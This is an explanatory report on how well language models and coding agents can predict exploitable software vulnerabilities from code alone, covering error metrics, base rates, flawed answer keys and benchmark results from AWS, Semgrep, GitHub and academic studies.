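# How well can language models predict exploitable flaws without running an attack?

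## What counts as a correct prediction?

Security teams use large language models to look for weaknesses in software. A team can give a model the source code of a payment page, a list of warnings from an automated checker or a diagram of a company network, and ask where an attacker could get in. Desk analysis means judging security by reading code, warnings, documents or diagrams, without running anything. Live testing means running the software or system to see whether an attacker could use a suspected weakness.

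Predicting flaws without running an attack takes few resources and can be done before a system is built, but it also produces plausible but wrong answers. Measuring how often that happens requires deciding what counts as correct. Studies define this so differently that two accuracy figures with the same name may not be comparable.

### A query that only looks dangerous

A bug is any mistake that makes software behave in a way its makers did not intend. Most bugs are useless to an attacker. "Vulnerability" is a narrower term, but how much narrower depends on the definition. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions. Four describe a weakness that could be exploited or triggered by a "threat source", which is anyone or anything that might do the harm, from a criminal group to a careless employee. Another covers any software error that causes "an unintended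 behavior", which includes nearly every bug.

Safety decisions need a stricter definition. An exploitable flaw is a weakness that an attacker can use to do harm in the deployed system, with its mitigations in place. A mitigation is a check, setting or barrier that stops a risky-looking pattern from being exploitable.

Two public catalogues supply most of the labels. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness. *New to CWE*, MITRE's introduction to the list it hosts, defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities "under certain circumstances". A number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register identifies a specific vulnerability in a specific product. A CWE label on a piece of code therefore identifies a type of mistake but does not show whether anyone can exploit it there.

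SQL injection, number 89 in the CWE list, shows the difference. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Injection becomes possible, as the US cybersecurity agency and the FBI explain in CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), when a program puts a visitor's text directly into a command, so that the database may run part of the text as an instruction. Now consider this query, from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers:

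`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The question mark is a placeholder for a name that comes from a visitor. The program fixes the command first and passes the visitor's text separately (programmers call this a parameterised query), so the database treats whatever arrives as a name to look up. If a visitor types database commands into the form, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name. Reviewers learn to be wary of visitor input in a query, and AWS's *The state of AI for security*, a post from Amazon's cloud business, uses almost the same case to show how a model can match that pattern and wrongly report SQL injection. An analyst who wrote "user input reaches a database query" about the same line would be right.

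The mitigation can be outside the code. AWS also built test cases in which identical code is exploitable in one deployment and harmless in another, where a network rule blocks the path.

### From an alarm to an attack

The weakest evidence for an exploitable flaw is an alarm from a static analysis scanner, a program that inspects code without running it. An alarm means that the code matches a rule, and it gives a location and usually a weakness type. Scanning is fast. In *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026), running two scanners over 1,355 Python files took 77 seconds.

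A model's reasoning explains how outside input could reach the dangerous operation and whether a mitigation would block it. A reader can check this explanation, unlike a bare alarm, but it is still a hypothesis drawn from text. Pourleyli and colleagues ran their model five times on each file that the scanners had passed and kept only the suspicions that came up in at least three runs. Repeating runs this way filters out occasional errors, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

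A reviewer who agrees with the model adds a second judgement, and sometimes information the model didn't have, such as how the company has configured its servers. This agreement is stronger evidence when the reviewer judges independently. Someone who has already read a confident explanation may be influenced by it, so careful studies hide the first verdict from their reviewers.

A proof of concept demonstrates, by running something, that a person can trigger the flaw, at least under the conditions of the test. It does not show whether an attacker could do so in the deployed system. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used execution to re-examine tens of thousands of supposedly vulnerable functions (named blocks of code), and states that its verdict "confirmed" makes no claim about whether an attacker can reach the defect.

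Use by real attackers shows that a flaw is exploitable. CISA and the FBI, for example, issued their alert after a campaign exploited SQL injection flaws in a file transfer product and affected thousands of organisations. This evidence comes too late for the victims. A lack of attacks is also only weak evidence that a flaw can't be exploited, since attackers have no reason to use every flaw that would work.

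Pourleyli and colleagues describe scanning, reasoning and execution as a "hierarchy of evidence". The ordering mostly holds, but an engineer's knowledge that a firewall blocks the path may be better evidence than a proof of concept run on an isolated fragment of the code.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a reviewer, human or model, examines 1,000 pieces of code, of which ten hold an exploitable flaw. The reviewer misses one flaw in ten and wrongly flags one safe piece in ten. Every verdict then falls into one of four boxes:

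| | Really exploitable | Really safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported as a flaw** | 9 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) |
| **Passed as safe** | 1 (false negative) | 891 (true negatives) |

Four measures come out of the table:

- The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the reviewer wrongly flags: 99 of 990, or 10%.
- The false negative rate is the share of real flaws that the reviewer misses: 1 of 10, or 10%.
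- Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real: 9 of 108, or about 8%.
- Coverage, also known as recall, is the share of known flaws that the reviewer names: 9 of 10, or 90%. It always equals one minus the false negative rate.

Many reports use "false positive rate" to mean the share of reported items that are false alarms. In the example, that share is 99 of 108, or 92%. The actual false positive rate is 10%, because it divides the same 99 false alarms by all safe items instead of all reported ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) defines the false alarm rate as the probability of an alarm when nothing is wrong, but later remarks that "a 50% false alarm rate" with 100 alarms would be intolerable, which seems to mean that half of the alarms are false. "True positive rate" causes similar trouble, since Axelsson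 uses it for coverage and some security reports use it for precision. Readers can tell which measure a study used by checking what it counted. If it counted only findings and how many of them were wrong, it measured precision, because a false positive rate also requires the number of safe items that the reviewer did not report.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of whether a model can tell vulnerable code from safe code. AWS points out that a model that labels everything vulnerable scores about 50% on a test where half the samples are vulnerable. On the merged dataset that Zhang and Chen released, where 2.96% of functions are vulnerable, a program that calls everything safe scores 97.04%.

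Precision depends on the two error rates and on the base rate, which is how common real flaws are among the items examined. Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the false negative rate and *f* for the false positive rate. Among *N* items there are *bN* real flaws, and the reviewer reports a share 1 − *m* of them, which makes *b*(1 − *m*)*N* true reports. There are (1 − *b*)*N* safe items, and the reviewer flags a share *f* of them, which makes (1 − *b*)*fN* false reports. Precision is the true reports divided by all reports, and *N* cancels:

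precision = *b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

If both error rates are 10% and half of the items are flawed, precision is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If only one in a hundred is flawed, precision is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. Precision falls because there are far more safe items to flag wrongly, even though the reviewer's error rates are the same. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, does the same calculation for false alarms. With 1% of network traffic hostile and a detector that is 90% accurate, about 92% of alarms are false.

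The 10% figure matches the AWS standard, which sets false positive and false negative rates below 10% as the minimum for production use. About half of the AWS test set is vulnerable, so a reviewer with 10% error rates would have a precision of about 90% there. On a mix like Zhang and Chen's, the same reviewer's precision would be about 22%. If one item in a hundred were flawed, a reviewer would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% to find 90% of the flaws with 90% precision.

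Axelsson's own example, which was even harsher, concerned programs that watch a computer system for break-ins. He imagined a site that logs a million records a day, twenty of which belong to intrusions. A detector that flagged all twenty and raised a false alarm on one in every 100,000 harmless records would be right in about two thirds of its alarms. With one false alarm per thousand harmless records, it would be right in about 2%, and Axelsson expected that at that rate the staff would already have stopped paying attention.

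When flaws are rare, verdicts of "safe" also look more impressive than they are. In the table, 891 of the 892 items that the reviewer passed are safe, but so are 990 of all 1,000 items. The review therefore lowers the risk of a flaw from 1% for any item to about 0.1% for a passed one, which is useful but much less impressive than "99.9% correct" sounds.

### Why a failed attack proves little

All of this arithmetic assumes that every item is correctly labeled as exploitable or safe. A working attack shows that an item is exploitable, but no equivalent observation shows that one is safe. Herley (2016) writes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse." A tester who fails to break something may have tried the wrong input, given up too early, or lacked an outside service that the flaw depends on.

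Pourleyli and colleagues had their model name suspected flaws in files that both scanners had passed. A second stage then tried to trigger each one inside a sealed container with no network access. Of 394 suspected flaws, it confirmed 120, found partial evidence for 20, failed to trigger 208 and could not properly assess 46. The researchers warn that a suspected flaw that was not triggered may still be real. Assuming the 120 confirmations are correct, the model's precision could be anywhere from about 30%, if every other suspicion was mistaken, to 100%, if every other suspicion was a real flaw that the tests failed to reach. The tests alone cannot narrow that range. They also cannot give a false negative rate, because the team tested only what the model had suspected.

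Code can also run cleanly because the tested sample is incomplete. In one of Zhang and Chen's cases, the dataset held a 23-line extract of a 129-line function. The fault was in the missing part, and the extract compiled and ran without errors. Zhang and Chen therefore overturn a "vulnerable" label only if the case passes seven checks and the source code shows why the original label is wrong. The checks include proof that the disputed line ran, a tool that can detect that kind of fault, and a record of how far the search went. They recorded cases that fell short as "attacked but undecided", which made up 22.3% of all cases.

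AWS observes that a model's extra passes over code that may be safe "re-sample the same judgment" and confirm nothing. Researchers can therefore score correctly predicted flaws with some confidence, but their count of correct "safe" verdicts depends on the answer key they chose.

### Where the answer key comes from

Some studies plant the flaws themselves or use test suites with planted flaws, such as Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark, so the right answers should be known. *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on an automated flaw-finding system, describes two problems with testing language models on these suites: the models may have seen the tests during training, and artificial code contains structural quirks that a model can use to find the answer without understanding the flaw. The suites' answers can also be wrong. SonarSource's *Takeaways from building a SAST product* rejects 372 of the OWASP Benchmark's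 1,572 injection cases, some of them because they count creating a file object as a flaw even if nothing reads or writes the file. SonarSource had an interest in the outcome, since it sells a scanner and quotes a good score for it on the 1,200 cases it kept. Its complaint about file objects still seems fair, because a risky pattern is not necessarily an exploitable flaw.

AWS generated new samples and excluded any whose label reviewers disagreed about from scoring, instead of correcting the label. This keeps wrong labels out of the answer key, but it also leaves out the cases on which informed reviewers differ. A human check of 100 scored samples found no label errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

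Most larger datasets are built from security fixes. A researcher finds the change that fixed a known CVE, then labels the old version of each altered function vulnerable and the new version safe. This yields many real flaws, but fixes can also change functions that weren't vulnerable. One fix to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and the widely used dataset BigVul labels all four vulnerable, even though only one of the edits changes what the program does and the rest add logging.

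Zhang and Chen had an AI agent test all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in three such datasets. Execution confirmed 57.2% and overturned 19.0%, and nearly all the rest were undecided. The share confirmed ranged from 92% in PrimeVul to 40% in BigVul. *Mono* (2025) found that 31% of the entries in another collection, MegaVul, were mislabelled and a further 16% came from patches too ambiguous to decide. Errors on this scale change detectors' scores. When Zhang and Chen re-scored LineVul, an existing detector, on their corrected version of BigVul, its precision fell from 91% to 47%. Relabelling explains only part of that drop, because the corrected version also leaves out undecided cases and duplicates.

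Dataset builders have responded with filters. *Beyond True or False* (2026) lists the main ones: keeping only repairs that alter a single function, matching function names against the official CVE description, having a language model rate relevance while people check a sample, and using a scanner to verify the flaw. These filters remove noise but also bias the dataset. The single-function rule excludes flaws that span several functions, and the scanner filter favours flaws that scanners can detect.

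Expert labels are an imperfect remedy because experts disagree. Zhang and Chen calculate that two earlier research teams agreed on 77.1% of the 70 BigVul functions they had both judged, compared with 48.9% expected by chance. Some disagreements arise because the judges are answering different questions. Zhang and Chen's agent and one of the human teams differed over 21 BigVul functions, and in 17 of those the agent had triggered a defect in a function that the team called secure. The team had either attributed the reported CVE to a different function or decided that the change was not a security fix. Both could be right, since the agent tested whether the function was defective and the team judged whether it caused the CVE. The same team judged that none of the functions it called vulnerable could be identified as vulnerable from the function's text alone, so a study that gives a model only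 that text requires a judgment the experts could not make either.

Execution is the best way to establish which flaws are real, but it can also produce false results. In the first attempt on the zstd case, the test program itself made the faulty write, so the memory checker raised an error even though no library code had run. Zhang and Chen discarded the result but kept the record of it. When they reviewed a random sample without seeing the agent's verdicts, they supported 90% to 92% of its confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 93% to 99% of its decisions to overturn a label.

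Independence is harder to ensure when models do the testing. Pourleyli and colleagues used the same small model to propose and confirm flaws, and it confirmed all 29 it had proposed in two classes of weak random numbers. They caution that this may be partly self-confirmation, because proving such a flaw often means showing that the generator is not cryptographic, and the model had already identified this from the same cue in the code. They suggest using models from different families for the two tasks, or having human analysts audit a sample.

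## Can a model tell from code alone whether a flaw is exploitable?

In September 2026 AWS released the Deception Benchmark, a large set of code samples for testing whether language models can tell exploitable flaws from code that only looks dangerous. Most models, given one look at the code and no tools, caught nearly every real flaw, but only because they flagged most of the safe code too. Other tests have given much better results, some with the same models. Much of the difference probably comes from how the testers chose their cases and what they let the models see.

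### Code written to mislead

AWS generated all 14,822 samples for the test, covering 16 programming languages and more than 70 CWE categories. It tested the samples on leading models, made the samples harder and tested them again, keeping none that a model easily got right. The process used tens of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

Only 9,695 of the samples count towards a model's score. AWS mixed in the other 5,127 without marking them, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test. It publishes the samples but not the labels.

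To check the labels, AWS had several reviewers judge each one without seeing each other's verdicts or the reasoning behind the original label. Disagreements went to an adjudication step, and people reviewed any that remained unresolved. AWS repeated the process until reviewers contested fewer than 3% of the samples. Even if every contested label were wrong, that would explain little of the error rates that follow.

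AWS tested 12 models from five companies with two prompts each. The direct prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable. The other, which AWS calls "proof-of-exploit", asked the model to show that an attacker could use the flaw. Nothing ran in either case, so the "proof" was a written argument. These eight models show the range of results:

| Model | Direct prompt: safe code flagged | Direct prompt: flaws missed | Proof prompt: safe code flagged | Proof prompt: flaws missed |
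|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |

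When asked directly whether code was vulnerable, the twelve models flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe code and missed at most about 5% of the flaws. Mistral Large called practically everything vulnerable, so its answers were almost useless for telling flawed code from safe code. Precision ranged from 52% to 71%, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. It would be much lower on ordinary code, where flaws are rarer.

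The proof prompt cut every model's false-alarm rate, by 17 to 74 percentage points, but the models then missed between 7% and 44% of the real flaws. None met AWS's minimum standard, which requires both error rates to be under 10%. GPT-5.4 almost met the limit for false alarms but missed a third of the real flaws.

The proof prompt made the models say "vulnerable" less often, and for all twelve it also widened the gap between the percentages of vulnerable and safe samples they flagged. Asked directly, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 99.8% of the vulnerable samples and 95.7% of the safe ones, a gap of 4 points. With the proof prompt, it flagged 83.6% and 32.5%, a gap of 51 points. The models were therefore better at telling vulnerable code from safe code than their direct answers suggested. Claude Opus 5's gap grew least, from 53 points to 58, because it already separated the two fairly well when asked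 directly.

### A barrier outside the code

In 6,988 of the scored samples, which AWS calls code-level challenges, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a small fix in the program itself. In the other 2,707, the "environment-gated" cases, only the deployment settings differ.

One of AWS's examples is a program with a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests to places the outsider can't reach. The program runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, and in the safe version a Kubernetes network rule blocks the requests. AWS reports that models did worse on cases like this, flagging the code and ignoring the rule next to it, but its post doesn't include separate error rates for the two types.

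When the fix is in the code, it is on the path a reviewer has to trace anyway. For example, following a visitor's text from a web form to the database leads to the line that makes the text harmless. A network rule is in a separate file and a different notation, and the program may never refer to it. To count the rule as protection, a model has to work out that it applies to this program, that it covers the destination an attacker would need, and that no other route is open. A model that reads only the program has to give the same answer with or without the rule, so it will always be wrong in one of the two cases.

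It is reasonable to be somewhat wary of barriers like network rules, because an administrator can change a rule without touching the program and the flaw then becomes exploitable. A reviewer could usefully report "dangerous code, currently blocked by a network rule", but AWS's test accepts only "vulnerable" or "safe", so a model that flags the code for this reason is scored as raising a false alarm.

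### Hard cases, one pass and a vendor

AWS measured its error rates on samples that it selected for being hard, so GPT-5.6 Sol's false positive rate of 92% doesn't mean that it would flag 92% of the safe code in an ordinary program. The selection also makes it risky to rank the models. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the older GPT-5.4 with both prompts, but this could be either a real decline or a result of AWS hardening the samples against one model and not the other. Comparing the prompts is safer because each model saw the same samples with both.

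Tools used in practice also give a model more than one pass, so it can open other files, look up documentation and check its conclusions. AWS acknowledges that it did not measure such systems, but warns against assuming that they solve the problem. It argues that no test can confirm a verdict of "safe", and that more passes won't supply the missing knowledge if a model can't tell a working mitigation from a useless one.

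That is a good argument against having a model reread the same text, but a weaker one against tools that provide new information, such as the code of the function that calls the suspicious one. AWS's own results suggest that missing knowledge is only part of the problem, since changing the prompt made most models far better at distinguishing safe code from vulnerable code.

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a more everyday task. Most software includes packages that other people wrote. When someone discovers a flaw in a package, automated checkers flag every project that includes it, although many projects never use the affected part. The researchers, from Purdue University and the software company Red Hat, collected 75 such cases from 35 open-source projects. For each case, they asked AI agents, which are models that can take a series of actions by themselves,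 whether the project was really affected. The agents could search the code, run commands and look up the flaw online, and had up to ten minutes per case.

GPT-5.5 was right in 89.3% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 88.4%, averaged over three runs. Answering "not affected" every time would have scored 70.7%. GPT-5.5 missed 27% of the affected projects and Claude Opus 4.6 missed 12%. Based on the published figures, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged about 4% of the unaffected projects and Claude Opus 4.6 about 11%. With AWS's direct prompt, the same models had flagged 88% and 91% of the safe samples, respectively.

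Besides tools, the two tests differ in their cases and instructions. Shi and colleagues did not select cases that are hard for models, and they told the agents which flaw to look for. Their answer key also came from people who read the code for about half an hour per case, so the scores measure agreement with careful human reading. The agents did less well at explaining why a project was unaffected. GPT-5.5 chose the right category of reason in 78% of cases, although some of its answers marked wrong were defensible. The researchers reviewed five cases in which it had cited a setting instead of unreachable code, and found that both explanations held in four.

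AWS also has a commercial interest, since it sells security products and gains if customers doubt that a general-purpose model is enough. However, its own model, Amazon Nova 2 Lite, did poorly, flagging 89% of the safe code when asked directly. AWS withholds its labels, so outsiders can't check them, but anyone can run a system on the public samples and submit the answers for scoring.

### Searching a whole project

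Deciding whether one piece of code is exploitable is a narrower task than searching an entire project for flaws. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran automated detectors on 24 open-source projects and parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim and Jenkins, a tool for building software. The first version, from January 2026, covered five research systems that combine a language model with static analysis, and two conventional scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep. Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 385 of the warnings and judged 363 of them false, a precision of about 6%.

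The same study measured how many of 222 known flaws each system found. The systems with language models found on average 21% of those in C and C++ and 34% of those in Java. The two conventional scanners found none of the 64 flaws in C and C++. Their rules covered standard functions for allocating memory, for example, but not the Linux developers' own.

A revised version of the study added newer models, two more scanners and two general-purpose coding agents. Of 6,442 warnings, 5,896 were false alarms, a precision of about 8%. The two agents differed widely in precision. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, gave 44 warnings, of which 9 were false, a precision of about 80%. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 131, of which 103 were false, a precision of about 21%.

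Li and colleagues suggest that Codex did better because it examined each warning more thoroughly, making 32 tool calls per warning against 21 for Claude Code. But Codex made fewer calls in total, and its ratio is high partly because it reported so few warnings. The projects' real flaws are unknown, so these runs can't show how many Codex missed. The researchers also used Codex to label the false alarms, with people checking samples, which is a reason for some caution about Codex's good result.

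In the study, 63% of the false alarms occurred because the tool misclassified a harmless point in the program as one that mattered to security. In one case, a model misclassified an ordinary number in a Linux sound driver as a pointer to newly reserved memory, because the variable holding it was named "new", which is the C++ keyword for reserving memory.

Another 15% of the false alarms came from looking at too little of the project. For example, Claude Code reported that a function in the Linux kernel could fail without releasing memory it had reserved, but the function that called it released the memory. In about 9%, the tool missed a check or clean-up step on the path it was examining, and in about 7% the path could never occur. Vim, for instance, has two functions with the same name, each for a different operating system. A model treated both as running in the same program, but any one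 copy of Vim includes only one of them.

These shares depend heavily on which tools the study included. One configuration, IRIS running the older model GPT-4, produced nearly a third of all the false alarms, and 88% of its false alarms were misidentified points. Claude Code's mistakes were more varied, with 42% from misidentified points, 19% from missing context and 18% from overlooked checks. The labels are also imperfect. People checked 425 of the causes that Codex assigned and agreed with 88% of them.

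A newer model helped some systems far more than others. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 in IRIS cut the study's count of false alarms from 1,870 to 211. In RepoAudit, another research system, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4 raised the count from 385 to 395.

### Better precision, but most flaws missed

Semgrep, the company behind one of those scanners, has published two studies of coding agents, nine months apart. The earlier one, *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini on 11 large open-source web applications written in Python. Both models have long since been superseded. Together, the agents reported 445 flaws. Semgrep's researchers reviewed every report by hand, tested many on running software, and confirmed 46 of Claude Code's findings (14%) and 21 of Codex's (18%).

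Semgrep calls these percentages "true positive rates", but they are precision. The prompt probably lowered them. In it, Semgrep told the agents that someone had already reported several flaws of the type in question and asked them to find every one, which gives a model little reason to answer that there are none.

By June 2026 precision was much higher. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports on a set of open-source projects in which the company's researchers had established the real flaws beforehand, so it could measure coverage as well:

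| System | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a detailed prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% |
| Claude Security, Anthropic's own tool, with Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% |
| Semgrep Multimodal with Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% |

Semgrep changed the prompt, the projects and the models between the two studies, so the rise from 14% to about 70% can't be attributed to better models alone. The new prompt described what to look for, what to skip and how to investigate.

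Most of Claude Opus 4.8's reports here were correct, although it had flagged nearly all the safe code in AWS's direct test. A likely reason is that AWS required a verdict on every sample, whereas a model searching a project can report only the few flaws it is most confident about. That helps precision, but a low number of findings is then weak evidence of how many flaws remain.

Semgrep attributes the low coverage to the models overlooking endpoints, the addresses at which a web application accepts requests. On their own, the models missed up to 90% of them. Semgrep's product lists the endpoints by static analysis and then gives them to the model one at a time. With the same model, coverage rose from 12.6% to 43.5% and precision barely changed. Even the winning system missed more than half of the flaws. Semgrep's explanation is plausible, but the company sells the winning system and wrote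 the answer key, so the test should be repeated independently.

GitHub's Security Lab also has its models review a project in fixed stages, described in *How to scan for vulnerabilities*. A model first divides the project into components and records what each one is for, who can use it and where it takes input from outside. It then suggests the types of flaw that each component might have. In a separate step, without access to its earlier reasoning, the model checks each suggestion against the code. To call something a vulnerability, it has to cite the file and line and describe a realistic attack. The instructions also allow the model to report that it found nothing.

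GitHub ran this on more than 40 projects, most of them web applications with many users. The counts fell at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Issues the model suggested | 1,003 |
| Issues the model's own audit marked as vulnerabilities | 139 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 91 |
| Of these, false according to human reviewers | 20 |
| Of these, real but low severity | 52 |
| Of these, serious enough to report | 19 |

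Precision was 78% counting low-severity flaws (71 of 91 findings), but 21% counting only flaws serious enough to report. GitHub later added a stage to filter out minor flaws. It removed about half of them, but also marked as minor a couple of borderline flaws that the team had chosen to report. The published counts don't include how many of the 864 suggestions that the model's audit rejected were real flaws, so the false negative rate can't be calculated from them.

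### Different findings on the second run

Running the same model on the same code more than once can produce different lists of flaws. In 2025 Semgrep ran the same search three times on each of three applications, and the findings changed every time. On one application the three runs gave 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. Semgrep suspects that the agents lose details, such as function names, when they summarise a large project to fit it into their working memory.

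This creates a problem for companies that track flaws automatically. Their systems often mark a flaw as repaired once it disappears from a scan. If the model just missed the flaw, the system records a repair that never happened, then logs the flaw as new when a later scan detects it.

GitHub found that a second run sometimes gave entirely different results. It scanned each project a couple of times on average and pooled the findings. It suggests using a different model for the second run. Pooling should find more real flaws, but it also collects the false alarms from every run, so someone has to sort through a longer list.

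Results vary less when the question is narrower, but they still vary. Shi and colleagues asked agents only whether one known flaw affected one project. Over three runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 4 for GPT-5.5, and 10 for MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest model. Semgrep's 2026 post lists consistency among the four things the company measures, but gives no figure for it.

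### Which flaws are visible in the text

Semgrep's 2025 study is the only one of these to publish confirmed results for each type of web flaw. The models are old and some of the counts are tiny, so the table is a rough guide at best:

| Type of flaw | Claude Code: real findings | Codex: real findings |
|---|---|---|
| A user can open another user's records | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
| A user can get past the login or permission check | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
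| A file name can lead outside the intended folder | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| The server can be made to send forged requests | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
| An attacker's script can run in another visitor's browser | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |

Claude Code did best on missing access checks, where a program hands over a record without checking whether the user is allowed to see it. GitHub also had the impression that models are especially good at finding flaws in a program's logic. In its audit, the model marked 16% of suggested access-control flaws as vulnerable, compared with 13% of suggested script flaws. These percentages are weak support because they were counted before anyone had checked the model's results.

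The flaws that GitHub confirmed are better evidence. One was in Outline, an application for writing documents together. The code for changing a group's access to a document checked whether the user had permission to edit the document, when it should have checked for permission to manage its members. Both rules were written in the source code, so a careful reader could see that they didn't match. Conventional scanners tend to miss such flaws because each application has its own permission scheme.

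Reading code can still mislead when the flaw involves access checks. Many of Claude Code's reports of such flaws looked correct to Semgrep's researchers at first, and the researchers discovered the errors only by testing.

Models did worse when they had to follow data through many functions and files. SQL injection and cross-site scripting both depend on whether any step makes a visitor's text harmless before it is used. Semgrep's agents often lost track of the data between the server and the browser, or failed to recognise the step that cleaned the text. Li and colleagues found the same kinds of error in later models, which reported flaws in code that another function had already made safe.

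How well a model finds flaws in a program's memory handling depends on what it has to work out. RepoAudit, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 22 of 40 known cases in which a program failed to release memory, but only 1 of 10 in which a program kept using memory after releasing it. Eleven of the memory flaws it missed depended on the timing of tasks running at the same time, which is hard for a model to see when it reads code in sequence.

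Source code alone doesn't always show whether a flaw is exploitable. GitHub says that all 20 of its false-positive reports pointed to real code and gave sound evidence. Many were wrong because of something the code didn't show, such as a protection built into web browsers. The model had most trouble with desktop applications, where it is often unclear whether to trust the other programs running on the same computer.

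## Can a model sort a scanner's real alarms from its false ones?

A scanner can check a whole project in minutes, but someone then has to work through its alarms. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VulnSAGE*, ran five scanners on the 200 C and C++ projects with the most stars on GitHub and got 45,440 alarms for just five types of flaw. A language model could reduce this work by discarding the false alarms. In the best published tests, models removed more than nine in ten of them. Most of these filters also discarded some real flaws, and in one test GPT-5 discarded two thirds of the real flaws.

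### Why scanners raise false alarms

To find flaws such as SQL injection, a scanner traces data from a "source", where outside data enters the program (such as a web form), to a "sink", a sensitive operation such as a database command. It starts with a list of known sources and sinks and works out how values move through the code. It raises an alarm if it finds a route from a source to a sink and recognises no step on the way that makes the data safe.

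*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm from the OWASP Benchmark. A program puts three pieces of text in a list: a fixed word, the visitor's text and another fixed word. It deletes the first item, then puts the second remaining item into a database command. That item is always the fixed word, so a visitor can't affect the command. CodeQL still reports SQL injection because it detects that the visitor's text entered the list and that something from the list reached the database, but doesn't track each item's position.

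A scanner would take far too long to track every position in every list along every possible path through millions of lines of code. It has to simplify, so its designers must choose which errors to accept. Assuming that every path could happen will make it flag harmless code, and ignoring doubtful paths will make it miss flaws.

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran four scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, which has 1,325 safe cases. SonarQube found 96% of the flaws but flagged 95% of the safe cases. Joern flagged 7% of the safe cases but found only 8% of the flaws. CodeQL did better than either, finding 97% of the flaws and flagging 68% of the safe cases.

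Better rules can remove some of the false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) reviewed 500 false alarms in Java projects, 50 from each of the ten CodeQL rules that produced the most. In 37% of them, CodeQL had missed a check or condition that made the path safe. In 29%, the code ran only in a harmless setting, such as a test. In 28%, it hadn't accounted for who could supply the data, such as an administrator the program already trusted.

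The researchers then rewrote the rules to recognise these patterns. The new rules removed 82% of the 500 false alarms, but only 16% of everything the ten rules had reported, because many of the patterns were specific to one project. A language model might do better, since it can read a project's own safety checks without needing a rule for each.

### From an alarm to a verdict

ZeroFalse, the system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built, combines a scanner and a model in four steps:

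1. CodeQL scans the project. For each alarm, ZeroFalse keeps the type of flaw, the location and the route from source to sink.
2. A program collects the code along that route. It copies the line at each step and the lines between steps in the same function. Where the route enters another function, it also copies the call and the values passed.
3. A language model receives this material with 10 to 20 rules about that type of flaw, including operations that people often mistake for protection. It answers whether the alarm is real and how confident it is.
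4. ZeroFalse drops the alarms that the model judged false, which leaves a shorter list for developers.

In the example with the list, the model would have to work out which item remains in second place and dismiss the alarm.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested ten models on two sets of CodeQL alarms. The first set has 1,974 alarms from the OWASP Benchmark, 525 of them false. The second, OpenVuln, which the researchers compiled from seven open-source Java projects, has 58 alarms, 35 of them false. On OpenVuln, GPT-5 removed 32 false alarms and kept all 23 real ones. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b removed 33 false alarms but also discarded five real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept every real alarm but removed only eight false ones, although it removed more than 85% of the false alarms on the OWASP Benchmark.

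These counts follow from the published precision and recall. The researchers define recall as the ability to detect real flaws, but their figures fit the data only if recall means the share of false alarms removed. They don't report a false positive rate.

GPT-5 needed the extra material from steps 2 and 3. Iranmanesh and colleagues also tried a simpler prompt with the alarm and a few lines of code around each step. On OpenVuln, GPT-5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.62 with the simpler prompt and 0.96 with the full one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with the full prompt, falling from 0.62 to 0.37.

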